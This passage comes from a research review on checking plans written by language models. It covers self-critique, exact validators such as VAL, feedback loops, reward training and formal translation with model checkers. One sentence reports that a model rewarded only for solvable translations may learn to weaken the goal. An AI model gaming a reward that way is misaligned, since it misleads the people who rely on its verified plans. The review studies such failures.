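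Adding eight worked examples to the full critique prompt raised the result only from 79.5% to 79.7%. Taking five votes raised it to 84.6%, and taking two came within a tenth of a point of that, because the researchers counted a tie as a rejection. Requiring two critiques to agree before a plan passes protects against false positives with little extra compute.

The researchers also tried the Arizona State group's critique templates on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With problems in ordinary English and no step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised the solve rate only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With problems in PDDL and step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised it from 39.2% to 65.0%. So a newer model wasn't enough by itself, and both the notation and the instructions mattered.

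The model also needs some ability of its own. With the detailed prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller open model, didn't improve on Blocksworld.

A judge also needs the state from which it should trace the plan. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o, act one step at a time in simulated planning problems, where a single impossible action ended the run. Having the same model review each action before it was taken barely changed the share of runs that ended this way, which was 66% with the review and 67% without it. The share of runs that exhausted their budget of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%, because every rejected proposal used up a call.

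This critic had only the information the acting model had seen, and couldn't look up the current state. The acting models themselves checked the state before only 7% of their actions. Unlike the judge in the DeepMind loop, this critic reviewed one action at a time during execution, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But telling a judge to check preconditions helps little if it has the wrong facts.

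### Writing a plan is a different skill

The models in the DeepMind study are now two years old, and newer ones write far better plans. Corrêa and colleagues compared them with classical planners, which are programs that search for a valid sequence of actions. On 360 new problems based on those of the 2023 International Planning Competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with half an hour for each problem. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 20 and GPT-5 205.

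The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also no longer depends much on familiar words, and still solved 231 of the obfuscated problems. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the underlying puzzle, for example identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban from its structure. But this happened in only four of the eight domains, and it solved only seven fewer problems in total across the other four. Weaker models remain more sensitive. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that renaming the predicates cut one model's success on Blocksworld from 67.5% to 40.0%.

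Some of the valid plans run to hundreds of steps, and one by GPT-5 has 1,729. A model probably could not write plans that long without tracking the state fairly well. This is some evidence, though not proof, that a model that writes such plans can also check them.

However, a planner can choose plans that are easy to follow. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch, so it rarely faced complicated arrangements. A judge has to trace whatever plan it is given, including roundabout or almost correct plans that a good planner would never produce.

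The solve rate also doesn't measure whether a model can detect its own failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 problems unsolved, and VAL, not the model, sorted the valid plans from the invalid ones. A model could get the same score whether it was confident in all of its plans or in none. To measure how well a model judges plans, a test has to give it both valid and invalid plans and record its verdicts.

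### What direct tests have found

Few studies have tested whether recent models can check a plan step by step. The highest score comes from *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), which used plans from PlanBench, a widely used collection of planning problems, and asked models only whether each plan was valid. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, was right 99.59% of the time, compared with 80.37% for GPT-4o.

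The paper doesn't list the errors by type, but they can be calculated from the published rates. About 58% of the plans were valid. GPT-5 wrongly accepted about one in 200 of the invalid plans and wrongly rejected about one in 300 of the valid ones. GPT-4o accepted 3% of the invalid plans but rejected 32% of the valid ones, so it was far stricter than GPT-4 was on Blocksworld, where it approved many invalid plans.

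GPT-5's result would have been surprising in 2023, but the test was fairly easy. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and their shortest solutions take at most 16 steps. The benchmark has also been public for years, so GPT-5 may have been trained on some of it. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether the model found the real flaw in a plan, and finding the flaw was what GPT-4 did worst at.

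ACPBench Hard tests step-by-step checking more strictly, because its validation questions ask for the position of the first step that can't be carried out. VAL-style software can check the answers exactly. The benchmark covers 13 planning domains. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 on it, with 130 questions of each type. Using step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B each answered 93.1% of the validation questions correctly.

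Validation used to be among the hardest parts of this kind of test. On *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4o scored 78.4% overall but only 52.5% on validation. The newer benchmark asks different questions, so the two results don't measure progress precisely. But a model small enough to run on a single good graphics card can now usually identify the exact step where a plan fails.

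Newer models check plans best by reasoning in words. When Huang and colleagues had the models write a program to answer the questions instead, Qwen3.5-27B fell to 55.4% on validation and Gemma-4-12B to 28.5%. The programs failed mostly because the models encoded the problem wrongly.

A model can judge a plan correctly even if it makes some mistakes in tracking the state, though. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 76.2% on questions that asked for every fact that an action would change. Some of the facts it gets wrong may never matter to a later step, in which case it can still find the first impossible action. Such mistakes are acceptable when the model only gives a verdict, but less so when a planner will rely on its critique.

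Scores depend heavily on the form of the question. Averaged over all the models and prompts in the study, including some very small models, accuracy on validation was 71% for yes-or-no questions and 46% when the model had to name the step. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the 71% is less impressive than it looks. IBM, which hosts the benchmark's project page, notes a similar pattern for the open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B across the full range of questions. It did decently on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but struggled when it had to produce the answer itself.

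Huang and colleagues also looked for information that the models contained but didn't use. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own verdicts on the same answers were right 50% of the time. This suggests that some verdicts are wrong because the model fails to express information it already contains, but it doesn't show that prompting could get the model to use that information.

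A more basic limit is that tracing can show that a given plan fails, but not that every plan would. One type of question in ACPBench Hard asks for an action that can never become possible. Qwen3.5-27B got 6.9% of these right, and larger models and longer reasoning barely helped. The older models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had the same trouble, recognising that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs, even though they almost never gave up on a solvable task. So a model may correctly reject one plan after another without ever concluding that the goal is impossible.

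### Does checking hold up on long plans?

Theory suggests that language models may have trouble checking long plans. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They found that whether a transformer can learn to check plans longer than any in its training data depends on how actions change the state.

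In some domains, such as Blocksworld, every effect of an action changes something. The hand can only pick up a block when it is empty and can only put one down when it is full. In these domains, a transformer can check a fact by counting. It can track whether the hand is empty by starting at 1, subtracting 1 for every block the hand takes and adding 1 for every block it releases. In the invalid plan that unstacks C and immediately picks up A, the count is 0 before the second action, so that action is impossible. Counting works the same way for plans of any length, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers learn to do it under an idealised model of training.

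Counting fails if actions can be redundant. Suppose one action puts red balls in a bag, another removes all of them, and both are always allowed. After "add, add, remove", the count is 1, but the bag contains no red balls. The judge has to find the last relevant action instead, and the theory doesn't predict that a model will reliably learn to do this. Plans are even harder to judge when an action's effect depends on the current state. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so the judge has to determine whether the number of relevant presses is odd or even.

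The experiments matched the theory. The researchers trained small models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the domains where counting works and fell with length in the version of the coloured-ball domain with redundant actions. In Lights Out, accuracy was no better than guessing, but it was perfect after the researchers rewrote the puzzle with separate actions for every combination of lights. The description of a problem can therefore determine whether a model learns to check plans for it.

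These models gave a verdict immediately after reading the plan. Writing down each state makes the task easier because the model only has to work out the next state from the current one, so in principle step 150 is no harder than step 5. This may be why the detailed DeepMind prompt worked so much better than a general request for reasoning. But errors can still accumulate over a long plan. Suppose GPT-5's error rate of 0.4% came from ten-step plans, with an independent 0.04% chance of an error at each step. At that rate per step, about a third of its traces for 1,000-step plans would contain an error.

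It is unknown whether that happens. There seems to be no published measurement of how accurately a leading reasoning model checks plans of different lengths, or of which flaws it misses. Ramani and colleagues report a single overall accuracy, and Huang and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Huang and colleagues found that questions with longer plans were slightly harder on the dimension that includes validation, but the correlation was 0.11 and covered all eight types of question. The best breakdown by flaw is still the one for GPT-4, which missed impossible steps far more often than unmet goals.

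Researchers could easily run the missing test. They could take long valid plans that current models already write, delete a necessary action from some and swap two actions in others, then ask a model for the first step that fails and check its answers with VAL.

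## What does an external plan validator add?

A language model that checks plans can make mistakes, although newer models seldom do on short puzzles. If a formal description of the problem exists, a program such as VAL can check the plans instead. The user then never receives a plan that breaks the stated rules, and the planner gets accurate reports of its errors. Researchers have tried to measure these two benefits separately and found that the value of the error reports varies a lot between kinds of problems.

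### How the loop works

The basic method is called generate-and-test. With VAL as the judge and a limit of 15 attempts, it works as follows:

1. A program turns the problem into a prompt and sends it to the model.
2. The model writes a plan.
3. VAL checks the plan.
4. If the plan is valid, the loop returns it and stops.
5. Otherwise, a program writes a new prompt with the problem, the rejected plans and VAL's complaints, and the model tries again.
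6. After 15 failures, the loop stops without a plan.

VAL is sound, so every plan that the loop returns is valid under VAL's description of the problem. If the model never writes a valid plan, the loop returns nothing and the user knows that it failed. With self-critique, the user couldn't be sure that a returned plan was valid. A validator can't make the loop complete (certain to find a plan whenever one exists), because that depends on what the model proposes.

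*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) extended this loop to problems that no single validator covers. In its LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan and a bank of critics checks it, each for a different kind of fault. A controller combines the faults they find into one new prompt. A plan leaves the loop only when every hard critic accepts it.

Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each step is possible, the timing is consistent and there are enough resources. VAL can do this for PDDL problems, and a simulator can do it for others. Soft critics judge style, such as whether a plan suits the user's tastes or makes sense to the people who will see it carried out. Nobody has an exact test for style, so a language model may act as a soft critic, but the guarantee covers only what the hard critics check.

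Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting. Involving them would take too much of their time and risk the Clever Hans effect, where someone who knows the answer can steer a model towards it without meaning to. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Instead, experts help build the critics once for each domain, and users fill in missing details once for each problem.

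### How much of the gain comes from feedback?

In the 2023 Blocksworld study, GPT-4's score rose from 40% to 88% with VAL, taking an average of 4.18 rounds. This gain combines the effect of VAL's feedback with the effect of having up to 15 attempts.

In 2024, Stechly and colleagues varied the feedback GPT-4 received after each failed plan. Binary feedback indicated only that the plan was wrong, first-error feedback identified the first mistake, and all-errors feedback listed every mistake. In a further test, called sampling, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no feedback or record of its earlier attempts, until an exact checker accepted an answer or GPT-4 reached the attempt limit.

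| Puzzle | One attempt | Binary | First error | All errors | 15 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback made "very little difference" and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Their conclusion fits three of the puzzles. In graph colouring, for instance, 15 samples did at least as well as any kind of feedback.

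In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error led to 27 more solved problems out of 100 than binary feedback did, a difference far too large to be chance. Binary feedback did no better than sampling, so a record of failed plans seems to have helped little without an explanation of what was wrong. Listing all the errors was no better than naming the first.

In Blocksworld, keeping the most common of 15 plans solved only 42% of the problems, while using VAL to pick out a valid plan from up to 15 solved 68%. Extra attempts therefore helped little without a way to recognise a valid plan. Adding first-error feedback, with the same limit on attempts, raised the success rate to 87%. Of the total gain of 47 points, about 28 came from repeated attempts with an exact check and about 19 from feedback.

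Comparing by number of attempts puts sampling at a slight disadvantage, because a prompt that includes every earlier failure gets longer and takes more compute each round. But even 25 samples solved only 72% of the problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues also concluded in 2023 that detailed feedback mattered little. They tested each level of feedback on 50 Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4 solved 37 with binary feedback, 43 with first-error feedback and 43 with all errors. The gap of six problems could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the larger gap found a year later.

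A validator also can't make up for a planner that almost never writes a valid plan. In earlier tests that Kambhampati and colleagues report, up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL brought the solve rate to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld.

### Why 15 tries didn't solve everything

Sampling GPT-4 15 times per problem solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems. If each independent attempt had a 40% chance of solving any problem, sampling would have solved 99.95% of them, because the probability of 15 failures in a row would be 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.0005.

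*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the correct formula for the expected share of problems solved within k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected share is the average of this quantity over all the problems, each with its own p. Using the average p for every problem overestimates this share, because many of the extra attempts go to problems that the model can't solve.

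Here is an invented set of 100 problems that comes close to GPT-4's results:

| Problems | Chance per attempt | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 15 | Solved in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 65% | 39 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 hard | 5% | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 25 impossible for the model | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 40% on average | 40 | 68 | 71 |

Other mixtures would fit about as well, but any that fits must include many problems on which GPT-4 had almost no chance.

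The same pattern appears beyond Blocksworld. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of failing every attempt at any single maths problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over a set of problems falls much more slowly, as a power law, because the hardest problems make up more and more of the problems still unsolved. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model solved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one sample per issue and 56% with 250. If it had had a 15.9% chance on every issue, 250 samples would have solved practically all of them.

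Problems vary in difficulty, and more samples barely help on those the model has almost no chance of solving. Feedback can raise that chance by giving the model new information. In Blocksworld, the model solved 87 problems with first-error feedback and 72 with 25 samples, so it solved at least 15 problems with feedback that it missed with sampling.

### Planning a trip

Researchers have also tried the method on travel planning. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests in ordinary English. One request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400 to spend. The prompt lists the available flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and the model has to produce an itinerary that meets every constraint.

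The critics were all ordinary programs:

- Format critics checked that the itinerary was machine-readable and had no missing fields. They ran first, because the other critics couldn't read a badly formatted plan.
- Commonsense critics checked, among other things, that every entry came from the data supplied and that the restaurants and attractions were varied.
- Hard-constraint critics checked the budget, room type, cuisine and transport.

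Gundawar and colleagues class the commonsense checks as style critics. These checks were exact tests written in code, although the general framework also allows language models to judge style.

With up to ten rounds of feedback, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate on 180 requests rose from 4.4% (8 itineraries) to 20.6% (37). GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 0 successful itineraries to 9, but produced only 2 with the format critics alone, 3 with the hard-constraint critics alone, and 5 with the commonsense critics alone. These numbers are too small to show which critics matter most, but they illustrate how the guarantee covers fewer rules when critics are missing, because an itinerary could then pass the loop and still break a rule that no critic checked.

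A fuller study, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), used newer models and added three scheduling tasks. When an itinerary failed, the next prompt listed specific faults, such as a hotel minimum stay longer than the visit or a breakfast on day 3 that wasn't in the data.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
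|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics in both studies came from the benchmarks' own scoring code, so any plan that passed them was correct by definition. The success rates therefore measure how often a model reaches a correct plan within ten rounds. They are little evidence of how hard it would be to write such critics for a real travel agency.

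A validator can also have false negatives, rejecting plans that are correct. The calendar checker in the scoring code assumed that each problem had one right answer, but some had several, so Gundawar and colleagues changed it to accept them all. The original checker was sound, meaning it never approved a bad meeting time, but it would have rejected some good ones.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback with sampling on TravelPlanner, which neither travel study did. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 5.6% of the requests in one attempt and 55.6% when it could write up to 800 independent itineraries. It solved 95.6% with Mind Evolution, a search method with the same limit. In Mind Evolution, a program scores each itinerary and describes its faults in words, and the model then analyses the better ones and rewrites or combines them. Using the larger Gemini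 1.5 Pro on the remaining requests raised the total to 100%.

On TravelPlanner, a search guided by the validator did 40 points better than sampling. Not all of that gain is due to verbal feedback, because the scores also determined which itineraries the model worked on. Still, the contrast with graph colouring is large. One plausible reason is that an itinerary is easier to fix one part at a time. A model can replace an unsuitable hotel and keep the flights, but recolouring one point in a network often creates a new clash with its neighbours.

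### What should the feedback contain?

VAL's error reports generally don't suggest a replacement action. Ray and Goyal tested whether a list of possible actions would help in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026). They used 50 small text-based games in which a player types commands to reach a goal. Two open models each had four attempts to write a plan of at most four commands.

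In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The simplest feedback was the game's error message, which gave only the position of the failed command. A second version also quoted the command, and a third added a list of up to 12 commands that would have worked at that point.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
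|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 28% | 16% |
| Position and failed command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus commands that would work | 72% | 58% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the list of alternatives. Models did about equally well whether they received the list as prose or as labelled fields. On a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the error message, without the list, solved no more games with eight attempts than with four.

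This kind of validator handles part of the planning, since the model only has to choose from a short list. The list also shows the wording the game accepts. The successful plan replaced "take spork" with "take spork from type 4 chest", one of the listed commands. A planner with a full PDDL description already has the action names, so it would probably gain less.

Narrowing the options helped in travel planning too. When a critic rejected a hotel, Gundawar and colleagues removed it from later prompts, so the model couldn't choose it again. GPT-4o's success rate on TravelPlanner rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, although the smaller GPT-4o-mini barely improved.

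### Training a model on a validator's verdicts

These methods leave the model unchanged, but a validator can also help train it by selecting good examples or supplying a reward. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) takes the first approach and trains a specialist model on plans that VAL accepted. When the model instead received VAL's error reports while planning, the reports only occasionally helped it fix a nearly correct plan.

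Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL as a reward in training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Their dataset had 40,000 planning examples from ten domains. After one pass of training to imitate the example plans, written in a shortened notation, 51.9% of the model's plans for new problems from the same domains were valid.

In the next stage, the model wrote three plans for each problem and VAL checked them. Valid plans received a reward of 1, plans that could be carried out but missed the goal received 0.1, unreadable plans received 0, and plans with an impossible step received −0.1. The training algorithm then made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring plans for each problem.

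Half a pass of this reward training raised the share of valid plans to 80.1%. Three passes of imitation alone, with the plans in standard notation, reached 82.9%, so the reward didn't produce a better planner overall. The reward did reduce the need for example plans, which a classical planner has to compute in advance, but a pass of reward training took about five times as long as a pass of imitation.

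Every version of the model scored 0% on 500 problems from two domains that weren't in the training set. Its plans were mostly well formed and seldom broke a precondition, but they went in circles or wandered without approaching the goal. The versions trained only by imitation failed in the same way, so the reward based on VAL's verdicts can't be the cause. The reward didn't help either, even though those verdicts were perfectly accurate.

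This result comes from one very small model trained on ten domains, and larger models trained on more varied problems may well do better. It shows only that an exact reward in some domains doesn't by itself teach a model to plan in others.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Validators usually check finished plans, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it gives one. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes reach a valid plan and then abandon it. The largest model in the study, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, failed on 32 of 100 elevator-scheduling problems. In 27 of those failures, it had reached a valid plan during its reasoning.

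SafeInferCom catches such plans by pausing the model when it writes a word like "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction. The model writes out the plan implied by its reasoning so far, VAL checks it, and one of four things happens:

- If the plan is valid, the system returns it and stops.
- If every step is possible but the plan doesn't reach the goal yet, the model carries on.
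- If a step is impossible, the system adds VAL's error report to the model's reasoning.
- If the same error appears at three checks in a row, the system tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 problems from five planning domains, with models of three sizes.

| Method | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no validator | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
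| VAL checks finished plans, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| VAL only stops the model at a valid plan | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| SafeInferCom, up to three rounds | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

For the 32B model, stopping in time accounted for more than half of SafeInferCom's gain. The 14B model benefited mainly from the error reports. The 7B model still performed poorly under every method, which again shows that a validator helps only if the planner has some ability.

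Interrupting the model didn't slow it down on average. With the 32B model, three-round SafeInferCom took 116 seconds per problem, compared with 132 for a single attempt without a validator, because it often stopped early.

The written-out version of the implied plan matched human annotations at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints. An unfaithful version could produce a misleading error report, but it couldn't cause the system to return an invalid plan as valid, because VAL checks the exact plan that the system returns.

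### Do strong models still need a validator?

Much of this evidence comes from old or small models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves more competition-style problems than the best classical planner, so an external check might add little.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with the same models in a pipeline that uses PDDL. On four sets of easy problems from PlanBench, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way, but GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6% with the pipeline. GPT-5.4 also did much better with it, solving every problem in three of the four sets. The pipeline does more than check plans, so these gains aren't due to validation alone.

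On harder problems, such as those Corrêa and colleagues used, even Gemini 3.1 Pro fails about a third of the time. As models improve, a validator will raise the solve rate less, but users will still learn from it which plans to trust.

Even a very accurate model can't fully replace VAL as the judge, because rare mistakes add up over a long search. GPT-5 approves about one in 200 invalid plans. If a judge made independent errors at that rate and the planner couldn't solve the problem, the judge would approve an invalid plan within 15 attempts about 7% of the time, and within 800 attempts, the limit in Mind Evolution, about 98% of the time. An exact validator would not approve an invalid plan, however long the search ran.

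A better objection is that anyone who has a formal description of a problem could give it to a classical planner and not use a language model at all. Fast Downward, a standard classical planner, solved all 500 problems on which Xu and colleagues tested SafeInferCom. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that such planners can be orders of magnitude cheaper to run on the problems they can handle.

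The loop is most useful where checking a plan is easy but no ready-made planner exists. Xu and colleagues give the example of VirtualHome, a simulated household. They could build a validator from its simulator but had no equivalent planner. There, SafeInferCom raised the 14B model's success rate from 20% to 59%, and to 69% with up to three rounds.

However strong the model is, a validator can catch only the faults it tests for. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 programming tasks, with a validator that ran one visible test on each answer. All 15 answers passed on the first attempt, but one failed a hidden test. Because the validator had found no error, the model never got a chance to fix that answer.

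## Can a model translate a plan into a form a validator can check?

People and agents write most plans in ordinary language, and few include the formal description that a program like VAL needs. A language model can supply one by translating the plan and the rules it must follow into a formal language that an exact checker can read. The value of the checker's verdict then depends on whether the translation means the same as the original.

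### From words to a formula

Here is a plan for replacing a kitchen tap:

1. Turn off the water.
2. Take out the old tap.
3. Fit the new tap.

It has one rule: leave the old tap in place until the water is off.

The translation starts with facts that can be true or false. Here `off` means the water is off, `removed` means the old tap is out, and `fitted` means the new tap is in. All three start false, and each step makes one of them true.

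Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for how facts change over time. One way to write the rule in LTL is:

`¬removed U off`

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula requires `removed` to stay false until `off` becomes true, and `off` to become true at some point. The goal is `F fitted`, where F means "eventually".

A model checker is a program that determines whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. If some run doesn't, the checker can return it as a counterexample. The tap plan has only one run, and it satisfies both formulas. Swapping the first two steps would make `removed` true while `off` is still false, which breaks the rule.

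The language model might instead translate the rule as `F off ∧ F removed`, where ∧ means "and". This formula requires the water to be off at some point and the old tap to be out at some point, in either order. The checker would correctly report that the swapped plan satisfies the formula, but anyone who followed that plan would flood the kitchen. The swapped plan would satisfy even the first formula if the translation wrongly made `off` true in the starting state.

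### Testing the method with NuSMV

Ramani and colleagues tried this method in October 2025 with an established model checker called NuSMV. Their plans came from PlanBench, which describes each situation, goal and plan in English and labels the plan valid or invalid. GPT-5 and GPT-4o each saw one worked example and then translated the plans as follows:

1. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable.
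2. The facts in the description set the starting values.
3. Each action becomes an update that changes the variables only if the action's preconditions hold.
4. A counter called `stage` makes the actions happen in the plan's order.

The property to check is `F goal`, meaning that the plan eventually reaches its goal. NuSMV then checks whether this property holds, unless an error in the translation makes it unreadable to NuSMV.

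| Model | Uncheckable translations | Accuracy on the rest | F1 on the rest | Accuracy when judging directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48 | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30 | 99.59% |

F1 combines the share of accepted plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that the method accepts. It runs from 0 to 100 here.

Both models did worse with the exact checker than when they read the plan and gave a verdict themselves. For GPT-5, translation also took about three times as long. The accuracy figures overstate performance because they exclude translations that could not be checked. If those count as failures, the method gave the right verdict on about 89% of all plans with GPT-5 and 34% with GPT-4o. Even on the plans that NuSMV could check, GPT-4o's translations were less accurate than accepting every plan would have been (about 56%).

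With GPT-5, most errors were false negatives. The published rates imply that the method rejected about one in 15 valid plans and accepted about one in 140 invalid ones. One likely reason is that a valid plan passes only if the translation gets every relevant fact right, while an invalid plan usually still fails when the translation contains a mistake.

This also means that a right verdict is weak evidence that the translation is faithful. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan meant, but don't say how many. Dantas and colleagues note that the semantic correctness of these formal models remains unverified.

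The encoding itself allows one such mismatch. If an action's preconditions fail, the update changes nothing, and the counter may move on to the next action. A plan with an impossible but unnecessary step could still reach its goal and pass, although VAL would reject it.

Translation still has an advantage over a direct verdict because it produces a formal model that other people and programs can read, test and reuse.

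### Valid code with the wrong meaning

A translation is syntactically correct if it follows the grammar of the formal language, so that a program can read it. It is semantically correct if it also means the same thing as the original. Syntax errors do little harm because the checker reports them, but its output does not reveal semantic errors.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures the two separately. It has 145,918 English descriptions of planning problems, each paired with a correct PDDL version. The model receives a description and the domain file, which defines the actions, and writes the task file.

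Two task files can look different but describe the same problem, so comparing their text isn't enough. The benchmark's program first adds any facts that the stated goal implies. It then turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether the objects can be matched so that the two graphs are identical. Zuo and colleagues prove that this test gives the right answer.

Given no examples, GPT-4o wrote files that a program could read 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. The highest score for describing the right problem was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers had trained on the task.

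Dantas and colleagues cite these two figures, so "24.8% to 34.2%" is a pair of scores from 2024, not a range for language models in general. The models also misunderstood the English less often than the scores suggest, since many errors came from adding object types that the domain file didn't have. They probably added these types because published versions of the puzzles often use them.

Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested three models on about 60 Planetarium problems each, without giving them examples. After the first attempt, a model could revise its file up to twice, using error reports from several programs and criticism from a language model.

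| Model | Semantically correct at first | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% |

So the strongest models can now translate this kind of problem almost perfectly. But the problems are small, the English is close to the PDDL, and the models are given the domain file.

The models' accuracy is less clear on problems with durations and quantities, such as fuel. Rosa and colleagues gave them 60 of these. The automatic checks accepted 59 of GPT-5.5's translations, but only 4 matched the reference file. For Opus 4.7, the checks accepted 56 and 15 matched. The comparison was so strict that a correct file could fail it. On Planetarium, all 60 of Opus 4.7's final translations were semantically correct, but only 46 passed the strict comparison. The harder problems had no exact test of meaning, so the true share of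 faithful translations could be much higher than the match rate.

Models have more trouble with extra requirements stated in ordinary language. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added a single sentence to familiar puzzles, for example that anyone who moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The models were given an English description and the names of the actions, and had to write formal descriptions of both the domain and the task. A classical planner or another solver then used these to find a plan.

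The added sentence often halved the share of correct plans, and even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, lost around 30%. When models could use error messages to correct their code, the remaining mistakes were mainly semantic. Models that wrote plans directly also did much worse with the added sentence, so translation wasn't the only difficulty.

### What the checker guarantees

An approval is reliable only if the formal plan satisfies the formal rules, and the formal plan and rules mean the same as the originals. The model checker establishes only the first condition. If a language model did the translation, the second rests on a fallible judgement, even though an exact program gives the final verdict. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, calls a valid proof of a mistranslated claim a "confidently wrong certificate".

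How often this happens depends on the material. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes a manual check of 50 translated reasoning steps that had already passed an exact logic solver. The check found 46 (92%) faithful. Three went beyond the original, and one changed the meaning by misusing a symbol. With a sample of 50, the true share of faithful translations could plausibly be from 81% to 97%.

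These steps came from arguments, not plans. But if a plan had ten rules and each independently had the same 92% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 43% of the time.

Someone will probably notice a translation error that makes a rule too strict, because the checker will reject good plans. If the error makes the rule too weak, the checker will let bad plans through, and nobody may notice until one of them fails.

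Better feedback from the checker doesn't solve this problem, because a planner or validator tests only whether a translation is internally consistent. In one set of 60 problems, Rosa and colleagues found that revision raised the number of GPT-4.1-mini's translations that passed all the automatic checks from 24 to 25, but lowered the number that matched the reference from 40 to 34.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, point out that a model rewarded only for translations that a solver can solve may learn to weaken the goal. They designed their training method to reduce this. Their model produced solvable translations for 70.8% of problems and faithful ones for 66.3%, so about one in 16 of the solvable translations described a different problem.

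### Catching a bad translation

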